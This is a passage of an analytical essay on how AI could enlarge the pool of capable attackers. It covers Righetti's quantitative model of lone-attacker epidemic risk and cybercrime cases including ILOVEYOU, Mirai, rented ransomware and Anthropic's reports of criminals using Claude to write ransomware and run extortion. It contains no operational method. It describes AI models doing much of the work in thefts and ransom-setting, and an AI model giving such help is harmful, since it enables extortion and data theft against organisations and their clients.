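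He used an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, based mainly on natural epidemics. Such averages depend heavily on a small chance of epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. Most of the estimates he compared lie between 1 million and 4.5 million if they include those extreme cases, and between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if they don't.

### Before and after a hypothetical AI system

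Righetti then supposes that an AI system passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, it raises the share of graduates who can make a virus within three months by ten percentage points. In the second, it helps graduates write attack plans that judges score at seven out of nine, whereas teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study. The 2025 laboratory trial neither showed a ten-point gain nor ruled one out.

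He also assumes that an AI system that could do this for graduates would probably help biologists too, so he doubles their laboratory success rate. He raises the rate tenfold for other people and doubles the intent rate for both groups of novices. The table shows the central values in his summary, with arrows where the AI system changes them.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
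| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Intent, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Operational success stays the same even though the AI system helps with planning. Righetti reasons that less capable people would now get through the laboratory stage, which lowers the average, and that the planning help roughly makes up for this.

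He ran the model 100,000 times, each time drawing the factors at random from their ranges. The medians and 90% intervals were:

| Result | Without the AI system | With the AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

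On the central figures, lone attackers would start an epidemic about once every 670 years without the AI system and about once a century with it. The number of people able to start one grows elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold because most of the added people are novices, who try less often in the model. These results assume that AI companies and governments add no new safeguards.

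Most of the uncertainty affects both columns equally. If biologists were ten times as likely to attack as Righetti thinks, for example, both chances would be higher. So if one accepts the scenario, the increase from one column to the other is less uncertain than either chance, and the overlap between the columns' intervals doesn't mean that the AI system might make no difference.

Righetti also considers an AI system that both spreads known skills and helps attackers find more dangerous viruses, which raises the ceiling of harm. The number of able people stays at 981,000, but escalation rises to 30% and average deaths to 10 million. In his model, spreading known skills alone adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Raising the ceiling afterwards adds another 38,000, taking the total from 14,000 to 52,000, although the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.0% to 1.3%. The second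 increase is so large partly because the spread of skills has already put the more dangerous viruses within reach of many more people.

### Which lone attackers account for the risk

Righetti doesn't say how much each group contributes once the AI system exists, but multiplying his central values for the first four factors gives a rough answer. He didn't publish the resulting figures below, which treat 67% and 33% as two thirds and one third. They count only attempts by people able to complete them. In the last column, everybody's intent stays at its original rate.

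| Group | Attempts per 1,000 years, no AI system | With the AI system | With the AI system, intent fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology PhDs | 6.0 (69%) | 12.0 (17%) | 12.0 (30%) |
| Science graduates | 2.0 (23%) | 44.0 (63%) | 22.0 (54%) |
| Others | 0.7 (8%) | 13.3 (19%) | 6.7 (16%) |
| All | 8.7 | 69.3 | 40.7 |

Biologists make about 70% of these attempts without the AI system and about 17% with it, while the graduates' share rises from 23% to 63%. For the case without the AI system, Righetti reports a yearly chance of attack of 0.35% for biologists, 0.1% for graduates and 0.05% for others. These are 70%, 20% and 10% of the total, so the rough method matches his simulation well.

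Nearly half of the rise in attempts disappears if the model holds intent fixed. One of the specialists and forecasters who reviewed the model thought including any increase in intent was too speculative, and two others made similar comments. But novices would still make 70% of the attempts with intent fixed, because the AI system multiplies graduates' laboratory success by 11 and biologists' by only two.

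The biologists' large share in the first column depends on their higher intent rate. If all three groups were equally likely to try, novices would make 87% of the attempts even before the AI system. The reviewers disagreed about whether training makes people more likely to try. Four argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalised, and two argued the opposite.

The model also implies many failed attempts. If people who would fail try as often as people who would succeed, there are about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide without the AI system, or nearly 80 over three decades. Novices make 98% of these attempts, and only about one attempt in 300 leads to a release. Over a similar period, the public database lists only the 13 individuals mentioned earlier. The model's total is about six times that number, and it counts only attempts to start an epidemic. Righetti suspects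 that the record misses many cases. If it doesn't, his intent rates are too high.

### Why the published figures don't quite match

Multiplying the central values gives about 4,300 expected deaths a year without the AI system and 35,000 with it, compared with 2,000 and 14,000 in Righetti's simulation.

The main reason is that some of the central values are averages, while his results are medians. His range for deaths per epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 million, but the average is about 2.5 million because a few very large epidemics pull it up. Multiplying by that average gives a figure well above the median of the simulations.

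This matters because expected harm is an average. If the simulated deaths follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, their average is about four times their median. The expected deaths would then be about 8,000 a year without the AI system and 58,000 with it. These averages are less stable than the medians because they depend heavily on the shape of the upper tail, where there is least evidence. But using the medians to compare lone attackers with other dangers makes lone attackers look less important than the model implies.

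The report's tables also differ slightly from one another. One gives novices an operational success rate of 26% instead of 33%, and another gives people without a science degree a laboratory success rate of 0.05% instead of 0.1%. The summary labels the operational figures as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but elsewhere in the report they are the share who would succeed. The abstract of Righetti's report on GovAI's website gives a rise in the yearly chance from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths.

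None of these differences changes the pattern. With 26% instead of 33%, biologists' share of the attempts would fall from 74% to 21%.

### What drives the uncertainty

Righetti attributes the wide intervals mainly to biologists' intent and to the small chance of an extremely deadly epidemic. The table shows why by dividing the top of his 90% interval for each factor by the bottom.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates |
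| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 10 times | 4 times |
| Laboratory success | 10 times | 40 times |
| Operational success | 2.5 times | 7 times |
| Intent | 100 times | 100 times |
| Escalation | 4 times | 4 times |
| Deaths per epidemic | 100 times | 100 times |

The number of deaths per epidemic strongly affects the total but not each group's share, because the model uses the same number for every group. The shares depend on how the groups differ in intent and in laboratory success. Better trials could reduce the uncertainty about laboratory success, but not about intent.

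The factors also reinforce one another. When Righetti raised only graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, median expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only their intent, to one per million, median expected deaths stayed below 33,000. With both changes, they exceeded 100,000. A test of skill alone would therefore greatly underestimate the danger of an AI system that made attacks both easier and more tempting.

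### The reviewers and the wider survey

Six specialists and five superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events in many fields, reviewed the model in spring 2025. Righetti chose the specialists partly for their differing views. The reviewers read a draft, gave a range for each factor, and then gave an overall estimate that could depart from what the model implied. He reports these medians, with the median low and high ends of their 90% intervals:

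| Estimate | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | The six specialists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance, no AI system | 0.15% | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) |
| Yearly chance, with it | 1.0% | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Expected deaths, no AI system | 2,000 | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
| Expected deaths, with it | 14,000 | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

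The close agreement is weaker support than it looks. The reviewers had seen Righetti's own estimates, which may have moved theirs closer to his. The medians also hide a lot of disagreement, since some reviewers gave intervals for the same factor that didn't overlap. The specialists' median chance of an epidemic tripled, while their median for expected deaths rose by only 40%. Medians of separate answers don't have to be consistent with each other, especially with six people.

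Their most important objection is that Righetti gives every group the same escalation rate and the same number of deaths after a release. The median specialist and the median superforecaster both thought escalation would differ between groups, and one reviewer expected biologists to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as graduates.

A much smaller difference would change the ranking. If the average release by a biologist killed five times as many people as one by a novice, biologists would account for about half of the expected deaths even with the AI system, and if it killed 100 times as many, they would account for 95%. The model therefore supports the claim that novices would make most of the successful attacks in this scenario, but they would cause most of the deaths only if their attacks were about as deadly as an expert's.

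Several of the inputs are based on a larger survey. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test about experiments that have gone wrong. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

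The survey respondents hadn't seen Righetti's estimates, so their answers are a better check than the reviewers'. But they aren't fully independent of the model, because he used the same survey when he chose his figures for laboratory success. The questions also differ, since the survey covers every human cause, including laboratory accidents, but only epidemics at least ten times as deadly as his minimum. Including more causes should make the survey's figures higher than his, and the higher death threshold should make them lower, so the similar results could be partly a coincidence.

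The Forecasting Research Institute later showed forecasters the results of the 2025 laboratory trial, in which AI made little difference to the main outcome. Most slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. After they also saw one another's forecasts, the range of their estimates narrowed notably. These changes are a sensible response to one trial, but forecasters can also converge because they have read each other's answers, without learning anything about the risk.

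### Whether to put numbers on rare attacks

Many specialists doubt that anyone should calculate the risk of terrorism this way. Engineers developed quantitative risk assessment for machines, whose failure rates don't depend much on what people write about them. Attackers can react to new defences, publicity and other people's attacks, so past attack rates may not predict future ones.

Experience is also a poor check on forecasts of rare events, as JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, has pointed out. Ten years without an epidemic would barely help anyone tell a yearly chance of 0.15% from one of 1.0%.

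Multiplying factors also compounds small errors, as in estimates of nuclear terrorism. Righetti warned his reviewers that treating the stages as independent tends to make the answer too low. One reviewer complained of losing track of their own opinion while working through the stages. Righetti also asked for a separate overall estimate, which lets reviewers correct the multiplied result, but only if they have some other way of judging the risk.

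There is also little solid research to build on. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the published work, found that studies in the field were new, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. It argued that determining whether AI increases the risk requires both a sound account of how it could do so and a robust way to test that account. Righetti offers a detailed account, but researchers have only begun to test it.

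He replies that AI companies and governments have to make decisions whether or not good data exist. A company that releases a model because an attack seems too unlikely has also judged the probability, but nobody can see what went into that judgement. His estimate has six separate factors, so critics can say which one they reject and work out how much it matters. He published an interactive version of his model so that readers can try their own values. He accepts that some of the uncertainty may be impossible to remove, and he uses the numbers alongside a discussion of the evidence, as other terrorism risk researchers have recommended.

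I find this reply convincing for comparisons but much less so for the headline figures. The model shows that nearly half of the rise in attempts comes from a guess about intent, and that a fivefold difference in deadliness would restore biologists to an equal share. Both would have been easy to miss in a purely verbal argument. The reply is weaker for the yearly chance of 1.0%, because its interval spans a factor of more than 80 and people will still quote the figure without the interval.

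Forecasters can earn some trust on questions whose answers can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters predicted the results of the laboratory trial more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. But a trial produces results within months, and skill at predicting how students will do in a laboratory may not carry over to predicting how many people want to start an epidemic. Righetti expects intent to remain harder to estimate than the other factors, though he thinks government agencies with private information may be able to reduce the uncertainty.

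## Cybercrime, where unskilled attackers are already many

Few people want to start an epidemic, but many want to steal money, and thieves have used computers to do so for decades. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than a million complaints in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Criminals also sell one another tools that do much of the skilled work. Cybercrime can therefore give some idea of how total harm changes when many people have a motive and the tools keep getting easier to use.

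### Two attacks by people with few resources

On May 4, 2000, a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, spread worldwide through emails with the subject line "ILOVEYOU". According to the Oklahoma broadcaster News On 6, investigators in the Philippines focused on two computer-school students whose combined thesis ideas could have produced it. Nextgov's *Love bloomed amid bureacracy* (2000) gives an estimate of 47 million infected computers in one day, while E-Commerce Times' *U.S. Mobilizes Against Future Viruses* gives 82 million.

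Nobody knows what the worm cost. In a news report archived by the Federation of American Scientists (2000), the research firm Computer Economics puts the worldwide damage at nearly $7 billion. E-Commerce Times reports that the same firm lowered its estimate from $10 billion to $8.7 billion, and News On 6 reports an estimate of more than $15 billion from Lloyd's of London. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000), Senate testimony from Congress's auditors, cites early estimates from $100 million to over $10 billion. GAO had no basis for its own overall figure. It pointed out that lost productivity is hard to value in dollars and that companies rarely disclose their full losses.

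GAO's details suggest cleanup cost much less than the headline figures. The US Department of Labor needed about 2,800 hours of work to recover. At $100 an hour that is $280,000, so more than 35,000 organisations would have to spend as much for the total to reach $10 billion. The Veterans Health Administration received seven million copies of the message but needed only about 240 hours to recover. These hours don't include the work staff couldn't do during email outages, which lasted six days in parts of one department. Lost working time probably makes up most of any multibillion-dollar estimate, and it is also the hardest part to measure.

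The second case is Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras, routers and video recorders built by three men who were all 20 or 21 when they pleaded guilty in 2017 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*). They first wanted an advantage over rival Minecraft players, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018). *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) found that the network grew to 600,000 infected devices. Its operators could use them all at once to flood a target with traffic and knock it offline.

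One of the three, Paras Jha, then posted the program's source code on a criminal forum, and other people built their own versions. In October 2016, attackers who included a juvenile used one of these versions to attack Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites (Infosecurity Magazine, *Minor Behind 2016 PlayStation DDoS Attacks*). Sony estimated its own losses at about $2.7 million in net revenue, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2020).

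There is no reliable total for Mirai either. A court ordered Jha to pay $8.6 million for attacks on Rutgers University, where he was a student. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacker Who Launched Attacks On Rutgers University Ordered To Pay $8.6m* dates the start of those attacks to November 2014 and the creation of Mirai to the summer and autumn of 2016, so much of that sum probably covers attacks that predate Mirai. In the other cases against them, the three men had to pay $127,000.

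Neither Mirai nor ILOVEYOU is good evidence about novices. Jha, one of Mirai's makers, was studying computer science, and Krebs on Security (2018) calls him a "computer whiz". However, Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that novice techniques could capture enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets, and people who reused Mirai's published code needed less skill than its makers. The two cases also don't show that harm rises in proportion to the number of attackers. ILOVEYOU did its damage by copying itself, as Joy feared a biological agent would, so one release by one or two people was enough.

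### Rented ransomware

Ransomware is software that locks or steals a victim's files so that a criminal can demand payment. Making it takes skill, but an unskilled criminal can still use it because the work can be divided. A developer writes the program and rents or sells it to others, an arrangement known as ransomware-as-a-service. Another specialist breaks into company networks and sells the access. The customer can then buy both, choose a victim and demand the money.

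Renting therefore gives many people an ability that only a few possess, but the customers still depend on those few. If one developer supplies a hundred customers, the police can disrupt all hundred by stopping the developer, at least until the customers find another supplier. Counting attackers would make the customers look like the main danger, even though most of them might be harmless without the supplier.

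Ransomware products bring in very unequal amounts. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) identifies 267 kinds of ransomware, using reports that banks and other financial firms must file with this US Treasury agency. The ten with the highest payments accounted for about $1.5 billion of the more than $2.1 billion paid in total. The table gives five well-known kinds, with averages calculated from FinCEN's totals.

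| Ransomware | Incidents | Total payments | Average per incident | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Akira | 376 | $120.9 million | $322,000 | $160,000 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 353 | $395.3 million | $1.1 million | $259,000 |
| LockBit | 353 | $252.4 million | $715,000 | $157,000 |
| Phobos | 202 | $13.3 million | $66,000 | $32,500 |
| Hive | 77 | $96.3 million | $1.3 million | $411,000 |

Criminals used Phobos in more than twice as many incidents as Hive, but Hive brought in seven times as much money. In every row the average payment is well above the median, so a few large payments make up much of the total, as a few attacks do in terrorism. The figures don't show how skilled the users were. Criminals using the more lucrative products may have chosen richer victims.

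### Unskilled criminals with AI

Criminals who now buy their software could have AI write it instead. The best evidence that this has begun comes from Anthropic's accounts of criminals it has caught using its Claude models. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a person in Britain who sold ransomware kits for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to write the encryption or fix technical problems without Claude. The seller had "only basic coding skills", according to the company's summary, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025). Anthropic doesn't say whether any buyer used the kits successfully.

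The table sets this case beside others from the same report and from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Who | Skill without AI | What AI did | Known loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Basic coding | Wrote most of the product | None reported |
| Lone data thief, 2025 | Not stated | Carried out much of the theft, set ransoms and wrote the notes | At least 17 organisations affected; payments unknown |
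| North Korean IT workers, 2025 | Apparently couldn't write code | Helped them get and keep programming jobs | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the whole scheme, according to the FBI |
| Lone political hacker, 2026 | Not stated | Helped develop tools and ran much of the operation | About 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters gang, 2026 | Varied | Did nearly all the work in one theft | Data from about 200 organisations in that theft; payments unknown |

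The lone data thief attracted the most attention. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Anthropic called the case "unprecedented". The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. If all 17 organisations had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, or about 1% of the ransomware payments that FinCEN recorded for 2024. That would be a lot for one person to collect in about a month, but this person gave Claude a set of preferred methods and may already have been competent.

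The North Korean workers do seem to have been unskilled, but they worked for a state. North Korea used to send people who had spent years at elite universities, which limited how many it could deploy. With AI, it can use people with much less training. The FBI's figure covers the whole scheme, so it doesn't measure how much AI added, but the case illustrates how organisations can also recruit from a larger pool when a job takes less skill.

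The cases in Anthropic's 2026 report show that one person with AI can now run an operation that used to take a team. They don't establish the report's broader conclusion that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", because the report has little information about what most of these people could do before. Anthropic also selected the most notable cases and says they aren't typical misuse. Highly capable attackers are gaining from AI too. One case is a Russian espionage operation that used AI at every stage against more than 20 organisations.

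### Attacks and losses

If many weak attackers drove the harm, losses should rise roughly in line with the number of attacks, but US ransomware losses haven't. The 2021 payment figure comes from Money Laundering News (2025), and the other figures come from FinCEN.

| Year | Reported incidents | Reported payments | Average per incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 1,403 | Nearly $1 billion | About $700,000 |
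| 2022 | 1,206 | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2023 | 1,512 | $1.1 billion | About $730,000 |
| 2024 | 1,476 | $734 million | About $500,000 |

Incidents rose by 25% between 2022 and 2023, while FinCEN puts the rise in payments at 77%. The agency's three-year total doesn't match that percentage and would imply a steeper rise. In 2024, incidents fell by 2% and payments fell by a third. There were more incidents in 2024 than in 2021, but criminals received about a quarter less money.

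The fall in 2024 followed police operations against ALPHV/BlackCat in December 2023 and LockBit in February 2024. The timing suggests that a few suppliers had accounted for much of the harm, and that other attackers kept the number of incidents up while earning less. The fall may also have happened because victims became less willing to pay.

Across all internet crime, losses have grown more in line with the number of complaints. Complaints to the FBI rose by 17% in 2025, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, while losses rose by 26%, to $20.9 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The average loss per complaint rose by only about 7%, so most of the increase in losses came from a rise in complaints.

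The Record's *FBI* reports that fraud made up 45% of complaints and 85% of losses. Investment fraud alone cost $8.6 billion, or about $118,000 per complaint. Deceiving someone into a false investment may take no technical skill, so investment fraud fits the argument from numbers better than ransomware does.

But each complaint represents a victim, and one organised gang can generate thousands of complaints. Neither the FBI nor FinCEN counts attackers, so a rise in complaints could mean more criminals or busier ones. The totals also miss a great deal, because the FBI's report relies entirely on incidents that people submit (CyberScoop, 2026). The FBI recorded $32.3 million in ransomware losses in 2025 (Security Point Break, 2026), less than a twentieth of the payments FinCEN found for the year before. The FBI says its ransomware figure is often too low because many victims leave out costs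 such as lost business.

### A model that includes the number of attackers

Nobody counts attackers, so Murray and colleagues had to estimate how many there are. They graded attackers on a five-point scale, from amateurs to the most capable states. Their nine models cover scenarios ranging from amateur phishing (tricking people with fake messages) to state espionage. They left out amateur attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, because amateurs generally can't carry them out.

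For each scenario, the team first estimated the four factors in its version of the expected-harm formula for a world without useful AI. It used government, police and industry data, mostly from before criminals widely adopted AI. It then estimated how each factor would change if AI could solve tasks of a given difficulty in two hacking tests. The team combined the estimated ranges using simulations, as Righetti did, to calculate the expected damage per year.

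AI available at the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. AI able to solve every task in the tests would increase it significantly further. These estimates assume criminals have full access to a model's abilities, including those that safeguards normally block.

The number of attackers is one of the least certain factors in the model. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one scenario, and they disagreed much more about how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about how it would change the chance of success. Language models standing in for experts often predicted much smaller increases in these quantities. The risk models' result that AI doesn't consistently favour unskilled attackers therefore depends on a factor that experts can hardly estimate.

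The models also don't directly measure how well AI deceives people, although crimes that rely on deception account for the largest losses the FBI reports. Murray and colleagues had no suitable test of deception, so they used scores on hacking tasks as a stand-in. If AI helps fraudsters more than hackers, the models could miss much of the increase in harm from people without technical skills.

### Crime for profit and mass killing

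A criminal who wants a ransom needs a victim who can still pay. In the 2025 extortion case, Claude analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. The profit motive therefore limits the damage such criminals want to do, whereas someone who wants mass death has no such reason to stop. Ransomware losses could stay moderate even if the same skills would allow far worse attacks.

Criminals can also fail many times and keep trying. Someone with a 1% chance of success per attempt who makes 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A person who must work for months on a single biological attack can't make up for a low chance of success that way. Large numbers of unskilled criminals can therefore do serious financial harm, even though a would-be mass killer with the same level of skill would be almost harmless.

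Victims can sometimes recover their losses, too. The FBI's recovery team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that thieves tried to take in the fraud cases it handled in 2025. Deaths from cyberattacks are rare, though Murray and colleagues note that attacks on critical infrastructure could kill people. The ILOVEYOU worm disrupted email at the US Department of Health and Human Services, and an official there told GAO that a disease outbreak at the same time would have put the nation's health at risk.
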